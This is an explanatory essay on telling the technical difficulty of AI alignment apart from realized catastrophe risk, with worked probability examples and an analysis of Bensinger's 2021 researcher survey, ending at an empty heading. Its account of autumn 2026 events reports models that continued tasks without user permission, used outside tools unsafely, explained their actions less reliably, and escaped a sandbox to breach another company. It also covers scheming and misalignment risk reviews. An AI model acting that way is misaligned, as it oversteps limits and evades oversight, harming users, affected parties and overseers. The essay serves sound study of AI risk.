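# Technical difficulty and realized risk in surveys of AI safety researchers

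## What is the difference between a hard problem and a likely catastrophe?

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. A system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or deployers intended. Misalignment includes small failures, such as a coding assistant giving a false account of its own work. It also includes the large failure that worries people who study long-term AI risk, in which a system more capable than its makers acts against their wishes and nobody can stop it.

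Researchers often estimate the probability of the worst outcome, an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A world in which people survive but never regain any control over their future would count. There are no past cases from which to calculate the probability, so each estimate is a degree of belief, and two well-informed people can hold very different ones.

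*Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, says percentages are useful because they give speakers common units, whereas words such as "probably" mean different things to different people. A commenter adds that numbers let people check whether several of their beliefs are consistent with one another. But the numbers help only if everyone has the same event in mind. Another commenter points out that AI takeover, human extinction, extinction caused by a takeover and the loss of all future value are separate events, whose probabilities may differ widely.

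Even when the event is clear, a single number can conflate how hard it is to make advanced AI do what people intend with how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Whether a hard problem leads to a bad outcome also depends on the research people actually do, which systems companies choose to deploy, and how everyone else reacts when something goes wrong. The LessWrong post makes a similar distinction between how hard superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is to navigate and how competently humanity will navigate it. Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey, sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, asked the same respondents two questions that roughly follow this distinction.

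The same distinction applies to diseases. A disease that is very hard to cure can still kill few people because it spreads poorly or quarantine works, while one with a cheap, reliable cure can kill many because the cure never reaches them. A doctor therefore cannot tell from the death toll alone how hard a disease is to treat.

### Difficulty and risk as probabilities

Technical difficulty is the probability that attempts to make advanced AI reliably do what people intend will fail, given a stated level of research effort. The definition has to include effort because most engineering problems get easier with more people, money and time. The claim "alignment is 50% likely to fail" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the level of effort. The same person might say 50% for a small field working against a commercial deadline and 10% for a large field with a decade to work on the problem.

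Difficulty is therefore better described by a curve of failure rate against effort than by a single number, and the curve's slope matters as much as its height. Two people may both expect a 50% failure rate at low effort, while one expects high effort to reduce it to 10% and the other expects a reduction only to 45%. The first has a strong reason to fund more research, while the second thinks the usual kind of research would barely help and may prefer to stop building such systems.

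Realized risk is the probability that a catastrophe happens, accounting for the research, deployment choices and societal response the forecaster expects. An estimate of it depends on the forecaster's views about the technical difficulty of alignment, as well as budgets, competition between companies, regulators and luck.

Four notions from probability connect these two quantities.

A *conditional estimate* takes some circumstance as given. A vertical bar means "given", so P(failure | low effort) is the probability of failure given low effort. Technical difficulty is a conditional estimate by definition. People who work on the problem often use such estimates. One commenter under the LessWrong post describes constantly thinking about the risk if scheming arises (roughly, if an AI system hides its aims until it can act on them), the risk if it does not, and the risk if a responsible company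 has a three-year lead.

An *unconditional estimate* averages over everything the forecaster thinks may happen, and gives each possibility a weight equal to its probability. With only two levels of effort, low and high, the unconditional chance of failure is:

P(failure) = P(low) × P(failure | low) + P(high) × P(failure | high)

A *joint probability* is the chance that two things are both true, for example that effort is low and a catastrophe follows. It equals the chance of low effort multiplied by the chance of catastrophe given low effort (the conditional estimate). The joint probability is never larger than the conditional estimate and is often much smaller.

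*Counterfactual effort* is an imagined level of research that differs from the real one while the rest of the world stays the same. A question about counterfactual effort can have a different answer from one that states a condition, even though the two sound alike, as a worked example shows.

### Two forecasters with nearly the same total

Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong in turn: the attempt to align an advanced system fails, a developer deploys the system anyway, and society does not contain the harm. Real cases would be messier, and this chain leaves out other routes to disaster, such as war and deliberate misuse, but it is enough to show how the parts combine.

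Forecaster A gives a 60% chance that research effort will be low, in which case alignment has a 50% chance of failing, and a 40% chance that it will be high, in which case alignment has a 10% chance of failing. The overall chance of failure is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 34%. A also gives a 70% chance that a developer will deploy a failed system and a 50% chance that society will not contain the harm. Multiplying 0.34 by 0.7 and by 0.5 gives a realized risk of 11.9%.

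Forecaster B has the same expectations about effort but thinks the technical problem is much easier, with failure rates of 20% and 5%. Weighted by those expectations, the average chance of failure is 14%. However, B is certain that developers will deploy a failed system and sees an 80% chance that the harm will escape control. Multiplying these probabilities gives an 11.2% chance of catastrophe.

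| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, given low effort | 50% | 20% |
| Failure, given high effort | 10% | 5% |
| Failure, averaged over effort | 34% | 14% |
| Developer deploys a failed system | 70% | 100% |
| Society does not contain the harm | 50% | 80% |
| Realized risk | 11.9% | 11.2% |
| Catastrophe, given low effort | 17.5% | 16% |
| Catastrophe, given high effort | 3.5% | 4% |
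| Catastrophe, given failure | 35% | 80% |

If a survey's only question were the overall chance of catastrophe, A and B would give similar answers, about 12% and 11%. But they disagree widely on the technical question, because at low effort A thinks failure is two and a half times as likely as B does. Questions about the chance of catastrophe at each level of effort would not separate them either, since those answers are also within two percentage points of each other. The disagreement would show only in answers to questions about failure by itself or about what follows a failure.

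The difference between A and B would also show up in how they responded to news. If both learned that a leading company's attempt at alignment had failed, A's estimate of catastrophe would rise to 35% and B's to 80%. If a research breakthrough cut the failure rate to 5% at any level of effort, A's estimate would fall to 1.75%, but B's would fall only to 4%, because B still expects every failed system to be released. So people with the same overall estimate of catastrophe can have good reasons to favor different next steps.

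If A's failure rates held in a more careful world, where developers deployed a failed system 20% of the time and the harm escaped control in a quarter of those cases, realized risk would drop to 1.7%, though the technical problem would be just as hard.

Forecaster A's beliefs also give three different answers to questions that sound alike. The chance of catastrophe given low effort is 17.5%. The chance that effort is low and a catastrophe follows is 0.6 × 17.5%, or 10.5%. The chance that a catastrophe happens because effort was low is smaller still, since some low-effort failures would have happened with high effort too. If every system that fails at high effort would also have failed at low effort, these unavoidable failures account for 2.1 of the 10.5 percentage points, which leaves 8.4%. A respondent who reads a question quickly could report any of the three in good faith.

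The example has so far assumed, for convenience, that deployment and containment do not depend on how much research people do. This is probably false. A society that spends heavily on alignment research is likely also to hesitate before deploying a system that has failed its tests. Suppose A believes that developers would deploy a failed system 90% of the time in the low-effort world and 40% of the time in the high-effort world. Averaged over the two levels of effort, the probability of deployment is still 70%. Yet the realized risk rises from 11.9% to 14.3%, because most failures occur in the low-effort world, where developers are now more likely to deploy.

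Conditioning on high effort also gives a different answer from asking what would happen if only the effort changed. Given high effort, A's chance of catastrophe is now 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 2%, but that figure describes a world that is more cautious in general. The counterfactual adds the research to the low-effort world and leaves its reckless developers as they are. The failure rate falls to 10% but the chance of deployment stays at 90%, so the chance of catastrophe is 4.5%. The 4.5% is the relevant figure for estimating what extra research funding would achieve, while the 2% is relevant for guessing how things will go after hearing that the world has started to take alignment seriously.

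### Low risk without a solved problem

Two events from the autumn of 2026 show parts of the chain changing independently. Both involve current models and fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of the catastrophic risks from its own systems. It raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that rating on separate claims, several of which correspond to links in the forecasters' chain. Two of the claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe and pervasive misalignment the company has failed to notice is very unlikely. The company also considers catastrophic harm from misalignment it already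 knows about "likely" to be mitigated, but harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside review of this part of the assessment on October 20. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that their best guess was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training. They judged Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

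In the terms of the example, METR accepted that the final product was small but not that the failure rate was. The low rating is therefore very little evidence about how hard alignment is, because a system that can't do catastrophic damage won't do any, whatever it pursues. The rating also depends on capabilities staying limited, and developers are working to increase them. A year earlier, in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had also agreed with the company that risk was low and cited limited capabilities as one reason.

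The October review is limited as evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, drew on much more non-public data to assess the risk that AI systems speed up AI research itself. It again found catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. That threshold belongs to a different threat model, so this finding does not overturn the October judgement on misalignment, but it suggests that limited capability is a poor safeguard to rely on for long.

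A low rating today is compatible with either forecaster's view of the technical problem, but how a reader should judge Anthropic depends a good deal on which view is right. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company mainly has some poor operations to fix if the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond those methods.

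The other event was OpenAI's decision, announced on September 28, 2026, to hold back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch it in October, but its own tests had found problems with deception and with what it calls scope authorization, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The model would continue a task without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. It was also less reliable than its predecessor at explaining what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

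Press accounts differ on whether OpenAI delayed or cancelled the release. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026, Associated Press) treats it as a delay. Either way, the decision affected the deployment link of the chain. The public could not come to harm from using a model that OpenAI had not released, so the risk from that launch fell. The decision did not make it easier to build a model that stays within its permissions.

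Jain's account partly explains why that is hard. Developers want an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) to keep going when it meets an obstacle, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to giving up early than previous models. But the same persistence can lead an agent to cross a limit that its user meant to be firm. CBS News reports that Jain called this a trade-off, and Digital Trends adds that OpenAI still found it difficult to strike the right balance and planned to investigate what had caused the regression.

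A delay can give researchers more time. If OpenAI used that time well, its next model would be less likely to fail, but only because the company had put in more effort. Technical difficulty, which is the failure rate at each given level of effort, would stay the same. An outsider's *estimate* of that difficulty could reasonably change, however. Someone who had assumed that a well-funded laboratory could keep its agents within bounds has learned that this one, on this attempt, did not, and might raise their estimate of the difficulty while lowering their estimate of the risk from the launch.

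Withholding a model from the public also does not rule out deployment, if "deployment" means any setting in which the system can act on the world. CBS News reports that over the summer of 2026, two models that OpenAI was still testing broke out of their isolated environment, gained internet access and breached another company, Hugging Face. In the week before the Astra announcement, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models, a step beyond withholding a release. According to Beaumont, OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

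## What did the 2021 survey ask, and what did it find?

*"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) traces the survey to an argument on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment research nonprofit whose staff tend to be more pessimistic than others in the field. He had made a public claim about what researchers elsewhere believed, and the survey was a way to check it.

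The argument began in late April 2021, when *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2021) split one version of the case for AI risk into six premises. Carlsmith put the chance that all six would hold and lead to an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. Bensinger objected in the comments that this implied about 95% confidence that no such disaster would happen, which seemed far too high to him. He also complained that people in the movement kept publishing low numbers about AI because high ones sound alarmist. One of his examples was 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization that in 2017 had put the risk of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century at between 1% and 10%.

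Bensinger compared that range with a prediction he had written in September 2017. He had predicted that at least 80% of the AI safety researchers at five organizations would give a probability above 10% that the research community would fail to solve one or more technical safety problems and that the future would permanently lose a drastic amount of its value as a result. The organizations were MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley.

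Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, offered the same day to bet against the prediction if Bensinger still stood by it, and doubted that it had been true even in 2017. They continued the discussion by email. On May 1 Bensinger mentioned that a survey might settle the matter, and two days later he began sending one out.

Carlsmith also replied, saying that Bensinger's picture of researchers outside MIRI did not fit his own evidence. He wanted more public data, preferably with each person's probability broken down into the factors behind it. The survey asked for two numbers but not for that breakdown. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to above 10%, according to a May 2022 note in Carlsmith (2022), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the later version of the report.

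### The two questions and their notes

Bensinger first planned to ask technical safety researchers only, with a single question close to his 2017 claim. Carl Shulman, who commented on the drafts, suggested adding something like what became Question 2.

Both questions asked for the probability that the future's overall value "will be drastically less than it could have been" because of a specific cause. The cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" in Question 1 and "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended" in Question 2. Respondents could type in any probability or give odds.

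The questions came with three notes. Note A defines technical AI safety research as good-quality technical work on getting highly capable AI systems to produce reliably beneficial long-term outcomes.

Note B explains what "not enough" means in Question 1. Respondents should compare our future with that of a world as similar as possible, except that civilization puts a huge effort into technical AI safety. As an example, Bensinger suggested imagining that people could emulate human brains on computers, and so gather ten thousand well-coordinated top researchers to work on the problem for 200 subjective years, or two million researcher-years in total. Subjective years are years as the researchers experience them, and on fast computers 200 of them could take far less calendar time. The work would be done well before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly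 any intellectual task a person can. In this example, the emulation technology changes nothing else about the world.

Question 1 is only about the shortfall that more research could have prevented. Bensinger adds in the note that he was not asking how our future compares with that of a world in which God hands humanity a perfect program. Our future might fall far short of that one whatever research people did.

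Reading Note B can change someone's answer to Question 1. One forum reader, who tried the question before the results came out, first thought it asked whether a lack of the right research would be the key reason for a lost future, and answered 2.5%. After reading the note, they answered 4%.

According to Note C, the survey asked both questions because the answers might be very different. Someone who thinks misalignment would remain a serious existential risk even after all that research might give a lower answer to Question 1 than to Question 2. It is less clear than the note suggests that the gap between the two answers measures technical difficulty.

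None of the notes defines how large a loss is "drastic". Respondents could see the survey's title, "Existential risk from AI", but people who use that term disagree about the threshold too. In the discussion of the results, Bensinger wrote that losing 10% of all the galaxies humanity could reach would clearly be an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord reserves the term for the loss of most of humanity's potential. A future that achieved 60% of its possible value would therefore be an existential catastrophe by Bensinger's standard but not by Ord's.

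Bensinger deliberately left the threshold vague. Many scenarios for an AI catastrophe would destroy nearly all of the future's value, and for those it makes no difference whether the threshold is 50% or 80%. But respondents who thought a mediocre future fairly likely could have given quite different answers depending on the threshold they assumed. Bensinger said he would probably include a number if he ran the survey again.

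### Who received the survey

Bensinger sent the survey directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He reached five other groups through a contact at each: OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker Carlsmith had written his report for. The contacts were to pass it on to everyone at their organization who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work. Shah had suggested adding Open Philanthropy and including people who work on strategy and forecasting. The survey ran from May 3 to May 26, 2021, though some people did not receive it until May 17.

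Forty-four of roughly 117 people replied, or about 38%. The number of recipients is uncertain because CHAI's contact gave a figure from memory, and FHI's contact shared the survey widely and thought that five to eight people on the list might not qualify. At OpenAI, the invitation went to a Slack channel with 85 members, with a request that only people who fit the description answer. OpenAI's share of the 117 is a guess at how many of those members fit the description.

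People who received the survey late had less time to answer it, but this probably did not skew the sample much. Among respondents who named an affiliation, the response rate was between 28% and 30% whether they received the survey at the start or in the middle of May.

Bensinger published the individual answers in an anonymized spreadsheet and left the analysis to others. Twenty-six respondents said they had done a lot of technical safety research, ten said they had done a lot of governance or strategy research, two ticked both boxes and six ticked neither. Twenty-seven named an affiliation: ten were from FHI, six from OpenAI, five from MIRI, four from Open Philanthropy and two from CHAI or UC Berkeley. Nobody named DeepMind. Some of the 17 people who left the field blank may have worked there, but there is no way to identify their answers.

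### The answers

The mean answer was 30% for Question 1 and 40% for Question 2, and the medians were 20% and 30%. These figures exclude one respondent, who gave ranges (10% to 50% for Question 1 and 10% to 90% for Question 2).

The other 43 respondents gave answers ranging from 1.9% to 98% on Question 1 and from 2% to 98% on Question 2. On Question 1, sixteen people said 10% or less and nine said 60% or more. The high answers pull the mean well above the median, and neither figure is a consensus.

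| Group | Respondents | Question 1 mean | Question 1 median | Question 2 mean | Question 2 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who gave single numbers | 43 | 30.1% | 20% | 40.1% | 30% |
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| All other named affiliations | 22 | 18.7% | 12.5% | 27.8% | 26% |
| FHI | 10 | 19.1% | 10% | 26.8% | 15% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 12.8% | 12.5% | 20.7% | 26% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 16.3% | 17.5% | 35.3% | 42.5% |
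| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| No affiliation named | 16 | 33.3% | 20% | 44.6% | 35% |
| Technical research only | 26 | 33.6% | 22.5% | 41.9% | 35% |
| Governance or strategy research only | 10 | 18.7% | 12% | 31.6% | 16.5% |

An early tally on the EA Forum gave a median answer of 10% to Question 1 for the 22 people at other named organizations. The median in the spreadsheet is 12.5%, because the two middle answers are 10% and 15%.

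MIRI's respondents gave far higher numbers than the other respondents. The other 38 people averaged 25% and 35%. Technical researchers gave higher answers than governance and strategy researchers, and this is only partly because of MIRI. Without its four purely technical respondents, the other technical researchers still average 28% and 36%. The governance and strategy group is so small that one member, who answered 80% and 95%, raises its averages from 12% and 25% to 19% and 32%.

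The mean answer to Question 2 is about 10 percentage points higher than the mean answer to Question 1, both at MIRI and among people from the other named organizations. The individual answers don't support the conclusion that the two groups disagree about the size of the risk but agree about how much of it more research could remove. The five MIRI respondents' answers to Question 2 differed from their answers to Question 1 by +40, +20, +2, −2 and −10 points. Without the person who answered 26% and 66%, MIRI's average gap would be 2.5 points. MIRI's median answer is lower for Question 2 (70%) than for Question 1 (80%).

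Of the 43 people in the full sample, 29 gave a higher answer to Question 2 than to Question 1, nine gave the same answer to both, and five gave a lower answer to Question 2. The mean gap is 10 points, but the median is 5, and 25 people gave two answers within 5 points of each other. Six people with gaps of 25 points or more account for over half of the mean gap, including one who answered 20% and 90%.

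Five respondents gave a lower probability for Question 2 than for Question 1, which seems odd at first. If too little safety research leads to disaster only through AI systems that don't do what their deployers intended, Question 1 covers only some of the cases in Question 2, so its outcome can't be more likely. These respondents evidently read at least one of the questions differently.

The results surprised some people who knew the field. Before publishing them, Bensinger posted the questions and invited forecasts. One forecaster expected a mean of 14% and a median of 6% on Question 1, with MIRI staff averaging 40% and everyone else 7%. MIRI's respondents actually averaged 70%, and those from other named organizations averaged 18.7%. Another forecaster guessed an average of around 20% on both questions but thought 15% and 30% were also plausible.

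### The 2017 prediction

To check his prediction, Bensinger counted the respondents who named one of the five organizations it covered and ticked at least one of the two research boxes. Of these 19 people, 11 (58%) gave an answer above 10% on Question 1, whereas he had predicted at least 80% would. Among the technical safety researchers, 10 of 15 (67%) did. If 80% of researchers held this view and the 19 were a random sample of them, a count of 11 or lower would occur only about 2% of the time.

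Bensinger accepted that the result cast some doubt on his original claim, and said he should have hedged more when he repeated it. He also thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but the survey cannot confirm this because nobody asked these researchers the question in 2017.

However, the prediction failed partly because its threshold was "more than 10%" rather than "at least 10%". Five of the 19 people answered exactly 10%. Counting them would have raised the share to 16 out of 19, or 84%, and the prediction would have come true. People who are unsure of a probability tend to choose a round number, and 10% was the most common answer to Question 1 in the whole sample. That makes it a poor threshold for testing what people believe, because someone who answers 10% may not distinguish it from 8% or 12%.

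All five MIRI respondents gave more than 10%, which means only 6 of the 14 respondents from other organizations did. For those organizations, Shah's doubts look well founded, at least about the claim as Bensinger worded it.

The 2017 claim also differs from Question 1, although Bensinger considered them reasonably close. The claim was that researchers would fail to solve a technical problem and disaster would follow. Someone who thinks no realistic amount of research would solve the problem could agree with that claim and still give a low answer to Question 1, because they don't think more research would have saved the future. The count of 11 may therefore leave out some people who agreed with the 2017 claim.

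The survey gives some support to Bensinger, who had been annoyed by 80,000 Hours' range of 1% to 10%. The median answer to Question 1 was 20%, twice the top of that range, even though the question covered only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. But the two are not directly comparable, because 80,000 Hours' range had a limit of 100 years and the survey had no time limit.

### Who is missing from the averages

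About 73 recipients did not answer the survey. If they would have averaged 15% on Question 2, the mean for all recipients would be about 24% instead of 40%. There is no evidence that their estimates were lower, but the average among the 38% who answered can be far from the average for all recipients.

Bensinger gave other reasons for caution. Some respondents had probably followed the forum argument, and the numbers in it may have influenced their answers. They may also have known that he considered the risk high, or that he worked at MIRI, and leaned toward the answer they thought he expected. He checked whether MIRI staff had been especially likely to reply and found only a slight sign of it. They were 15% of the recipients and 19% of the respondents who named an affiliation. The comparison misses any MIRI staff who left the affiliation field blank.

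Everyone on the survey's list had chosen to work on long-term AI risk, so the results could be biased even if everyone had responded. People who think a risk is high are more likely to work on it. If their estimates differ from other people's mainly by chance, the survey would overstate the danger. But a participant in the forum discussion pointed out that some people may enter the field early because they are quicker to recognize a real danger, in which case their high estimates would be more accurate than the general population's. The survey results can't show which explanation is closer to the truth.

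People quoting the result later can easily omit these limits. Bensinger (2023) wrote in *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* that 91% of the researchers surveyed gave "double-digit probabilities" on Question 2. The spreadsheet supports this figure, with 39 of 43 people at 10% or above. However, five of them said exactly 10%, so the figure would be 79% under the stricter wording of the 2017 prediction. The post also lists DeepMind among the researchers' employers, although no respondent named it, and leaves out FHI, which more respondents named than any other organization.

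A commenter under that post objected to citing the figure without a caveat about selection, and compared doing so to using a poll of philosophers of religion to show that most philosophers believe in God. The objection is fair for the averages but weaker for the gap between a respondent's two answers, because someone unusually worried about AI will tend to give high answers to both questions.

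## Does either question measure how hard the technical problem is?

Neither question measures how hard the technical problem is. Question 1 mentions technical research and Question 2 mentions what AI systems end up doing, but both ask how likely it is that the future *will* turn out drastically worse than it could have been. Someone who thinks alignment is close to impossible, and also thinks nobody will ever build AGI, should give low answers to both. One respondent in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* seems to have foreseen that low answers could be misread. After answering 1.9% and 2%, they added that they put the chance of humans achieving AGI at about 94%, so nobody should read their low numbers as doubt about AGI.

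### Two joint probabilities

Three letters help to state the questions exactly. L is a drastic loss of the future's value. T means that a massive technical research effort would have averted the loss, and M means that the loss came from misalignment. Then:

Question 1 = P(L and T)

Question 2 = P(L and M)

Each is a joint probability, and in each the loss has to happen. Technical difficulty is a conditional estimate, and neither formula contains one.

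Adding T or M to L also narrows the event. Suppose a dictator uses perfectly obedient AI to stay in power forever, and no amount of safety research would have prevented it. That is a drastic loss, but neither answer includes it because neither T nor M is true of it, so Question 2 doesn't fully measure the outcome either. In the discussion under *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, an organizer of a similar survey pointed out that a question about any existential catastrophe due to AI, without the "as a result of" clauses, should get higher answers than Bensinger's.

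T is true if the loss happens in our world but would not happen in the world Note B describes, which nobody will ever observe. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) studies quantities of this kind, including the "probability of necessity and sufficiency", which is the chance that an outcome would occur with some factor present and would not occur without it. If the factor is humanity making its actual research effort instead of the massive one, Question 1 asks for exactly this probability. Tian and Pearl had epidemiology and lawsuits in mind, where researchers can compare many exposed people with many unexposed ones. Civilization has only one future, so we can use the mathematics to check whether a person's beliefs are consistent, but not to check them against data.

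M is vaguer because Question 2 did not specify a world to compare the future with. One respondent, who answered 60% and 80%, asked which worlds to compare and settled on the default future and one in which AI systems somehow do what their deployers want.

It is also unclear what would show that a loss came from misalignment. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that a harmful outcome is not enough to show this, since an aligned system may do harm by accident and a misaligned one may do none. If nobody specifies the relevant intention in advance, people can describe almost any harm afterward as unintended. A respondent who describes harms this way would count every loss caused by AI under M, so their answer to Question 2 would be their total for AI catastrophe.

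### The gap between the answers

Some misalignment losses are ones that massive research would have averted, and the rest are not. Question 2 is the sum of the two:

Question 2 = P(L, M, T) + P(L, M, not T)

The losses in Question 1 divide in the same way by cause, into misalignment and everything else:

Question 1 = P(L, M, T) + P(L, T, not M)

Subtracting removes the part they share:

Question 2 − Question 1 = P(L, M, not T) − P(L, T, not M)

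The last term is the chance of a loss that research would have averted and that has some cause other than misalignment. It can't be negative, so P(L, M, not T), the chance of a misalignment loss that even massive research would not avert, is at least as large as the gap between the two answers.

The equation holds for means as well as for individuals, because the mean of the gaps equals the gap between the means, which isn't true of medians. The means are about 40% and 30%, so respondents on average gave at least a 10% probability to misalignment catastrophes that would happen even with Note B's massive research effort.

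The true floor is slightly higher, because five respondents' gaps are negative and a probability can't be negative. Counting those gaps as zero raises the average floor to about 10.6%.

A floor doesn't determine the actual figure, though, because two people could both answer 30% and 40% while holding quite different views. One thinks every loss would come from misalignment, and that research would prevent 30 points of those losses but not the other 10. The other puts 15 points on misalignment losses that research would prevent, 25 on misalignment losses that it wouldn't, and 15 on losses that research would prevent but that have other causes, such as a war between countries that better technical tools could have averted. The second person's figure for misalignment losses that research wouldn't prevent is two and a half times the first person's.

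The bound is much more informative for the respondent who answered 20% and 90%. If those answers are consistent, the respondent must put at least 70% on misalignment losses that massive research would not avert, and at most 80%, because the other 20% belongs to losses that research would avert.

Even 70% is not an estimate of how likely it is that no one will solve the technical problem, because research can also fail to avert a loss if researchers find a solution and developers don't use it. This respondent's comment was mainly about the many other kinds of work they thought humanity would need.

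When the answer to Question 2 is lower, the same algebra gives a minimum for the other term. Someone who answers 10% to Question 1 and 5% to Question 2 can be consistent, but must assign at least a 5% probability to losses that research would avert and that don't come from misalignment. Equal answers are the least informative because the two terms could both be zero or both be large and cancel out.

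### Easy, solvable and nearly impossible problems

Answers to Question 1 still seem like they should rise with difficulty. The simplest way to test this is to assume that every failure to align AI ends in a drastic loss, that every loss comes from misalignment, and that research never causes a loss. The answer to Question 1 is then the failure rate at actual effort minus the failure rate at massive effort. Tian and Pearl derive the general form of this result. They call the third assumption "monotonicity", which means that the factor (here, less than massive effort) never prevents the outcome (a drastic loss).

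| Technical problem | Failure at actual effort | Failure at massive effort | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 1 if research can also cause losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5% | 1% | 4% | 5% | 4% to 5% |
| Hard but solvable | 60% | 5% | 55% | 60% | 55% to 60% |
| Nearly impossible | 95% | 90% | 5% | 95% | 5% to 10% |

Question 1 measures how much extra research would help, which is little if humanity would probably succeed anyway or probably fail regardless. An easy problem gives an answer of 4% and a nearly impossible one gives 5%, while only the solvable problem gives a high answer. Someone who answers 5% may therefore be very optimistic or very pessimistic about alignment.

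The assumption that research never causes a loss may be wrong, because safety research could give developers false confidence or teach them how to build more capable systems. Tian and Pearl's bounds also cover this case. The answer to Question 1 can't be lower than the difference between the two failure rates, or higher than either the failure rate at actual effort or the success rate at massive effort. The last column of the table shows the resulting ranges. An answer of 5% still fits both the easy problem and the nearly impossible one.

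In a simple model from Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, each problem has a threshold, D, and people solve it completely once they have spent D resources on it. Someone who doesn't know how hard a problem is spreads their probability over many values of D. Under the table's assumptions, the answer to Question 2 is the probability that D is above the actual effort, and the answer to Question 1 is the probability that D is between actual and massive effort. For the easy problem, 95% of the probability is below that range, and for the nearly impossible one, 90% is above it.

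The band is very wide. *How hard a problem is alignment*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, estimates that all work on AI alignment and safety so far totals between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years. The two million researcher-years in Note B's example are roughly 75 to 550 times as much. The post also estimates 15,000 to 30,000 person-years for making steam engines safe and about 3.5 million for rocketry up to the end of the Apollo program. The post's figures came from chatbots, whose answers varied a good deal, so they are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

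The comparison with Apollo is too loose to take literally, because Note B's researchers are all exceptional and well coordinated, while the Apollo figure includes a lot of ordinary engineering. On a literal reading, if alignment needed as many person-years as Apollo, D would lie above the band, and someone sure of this should, strangely, answer Question 1 with a number near zero. Person-years are also a poor unit for problems that need a new idea. The post's example is P versus NP, the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mathematicians have put only 3,000 to 6,000 person-years into it, by the post's estimate, and it is not obvious that hiring more of them would help.

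People who consider alignment very hard don't all put it in the same row of the table. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and one of the best-known pessimists about AI, says in an essay on MIRI's website that the difficulty is not that alignment is "impossible in principle". He thinks a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that work, would probably be enough to solve it. His view belongs in the middle row, provided Note B's researchers could write that textbook before anyone has built AGI, without a century of experience to draw on.

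Großmann's view resembles the bottom row partly because of its wording. Großmann uses "not solvable" to mean that nobody can guarantee alignment across the open-ended conditions in which people use AI, which is a much weaker claim than a 90% chance of failure. The evidence that no guarantee is possible includes a proof that, for sufficiently general systems, no procedure can always determine whether a system meets an alignment requirement on every possible input. Großmann grants that such results concern the worst case and that narrow alignment problems may have solutions.

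Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, takes an intermediate position. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) uses a scale of difficulty by his colleague Chris Olah, with marks that include the steam engine, Apollo and P versus NP. Hubinger thinks the evidence has not ruled out that alignment is as hard as Apollo, and he is somewhat skeptical that it is as hard as P versus NP. This view concerns only technical difficulty and doesn't imply any particular answer to Question 1.

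To turn a view of the problem's difficulty into an answer, a respondent needs to know how much research reduces the risk, and nobody has measured this. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how fast to develop AI, treats it as the central unknown. The paper measures danger by cumulative hazard, H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For the cases in the table, massive research removes 0.04 units of hazard from the easy problem, 0.87 from the solvable one and 0.69 from the nearly impossible one, where it doubles the chance of survival from 5% to 10%. Question 1 uses percentage points instead, and on that measure the doubling is barely larger than the small improvement to the easy problem, where the risk was already low.

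### Deployment and response in Question 2

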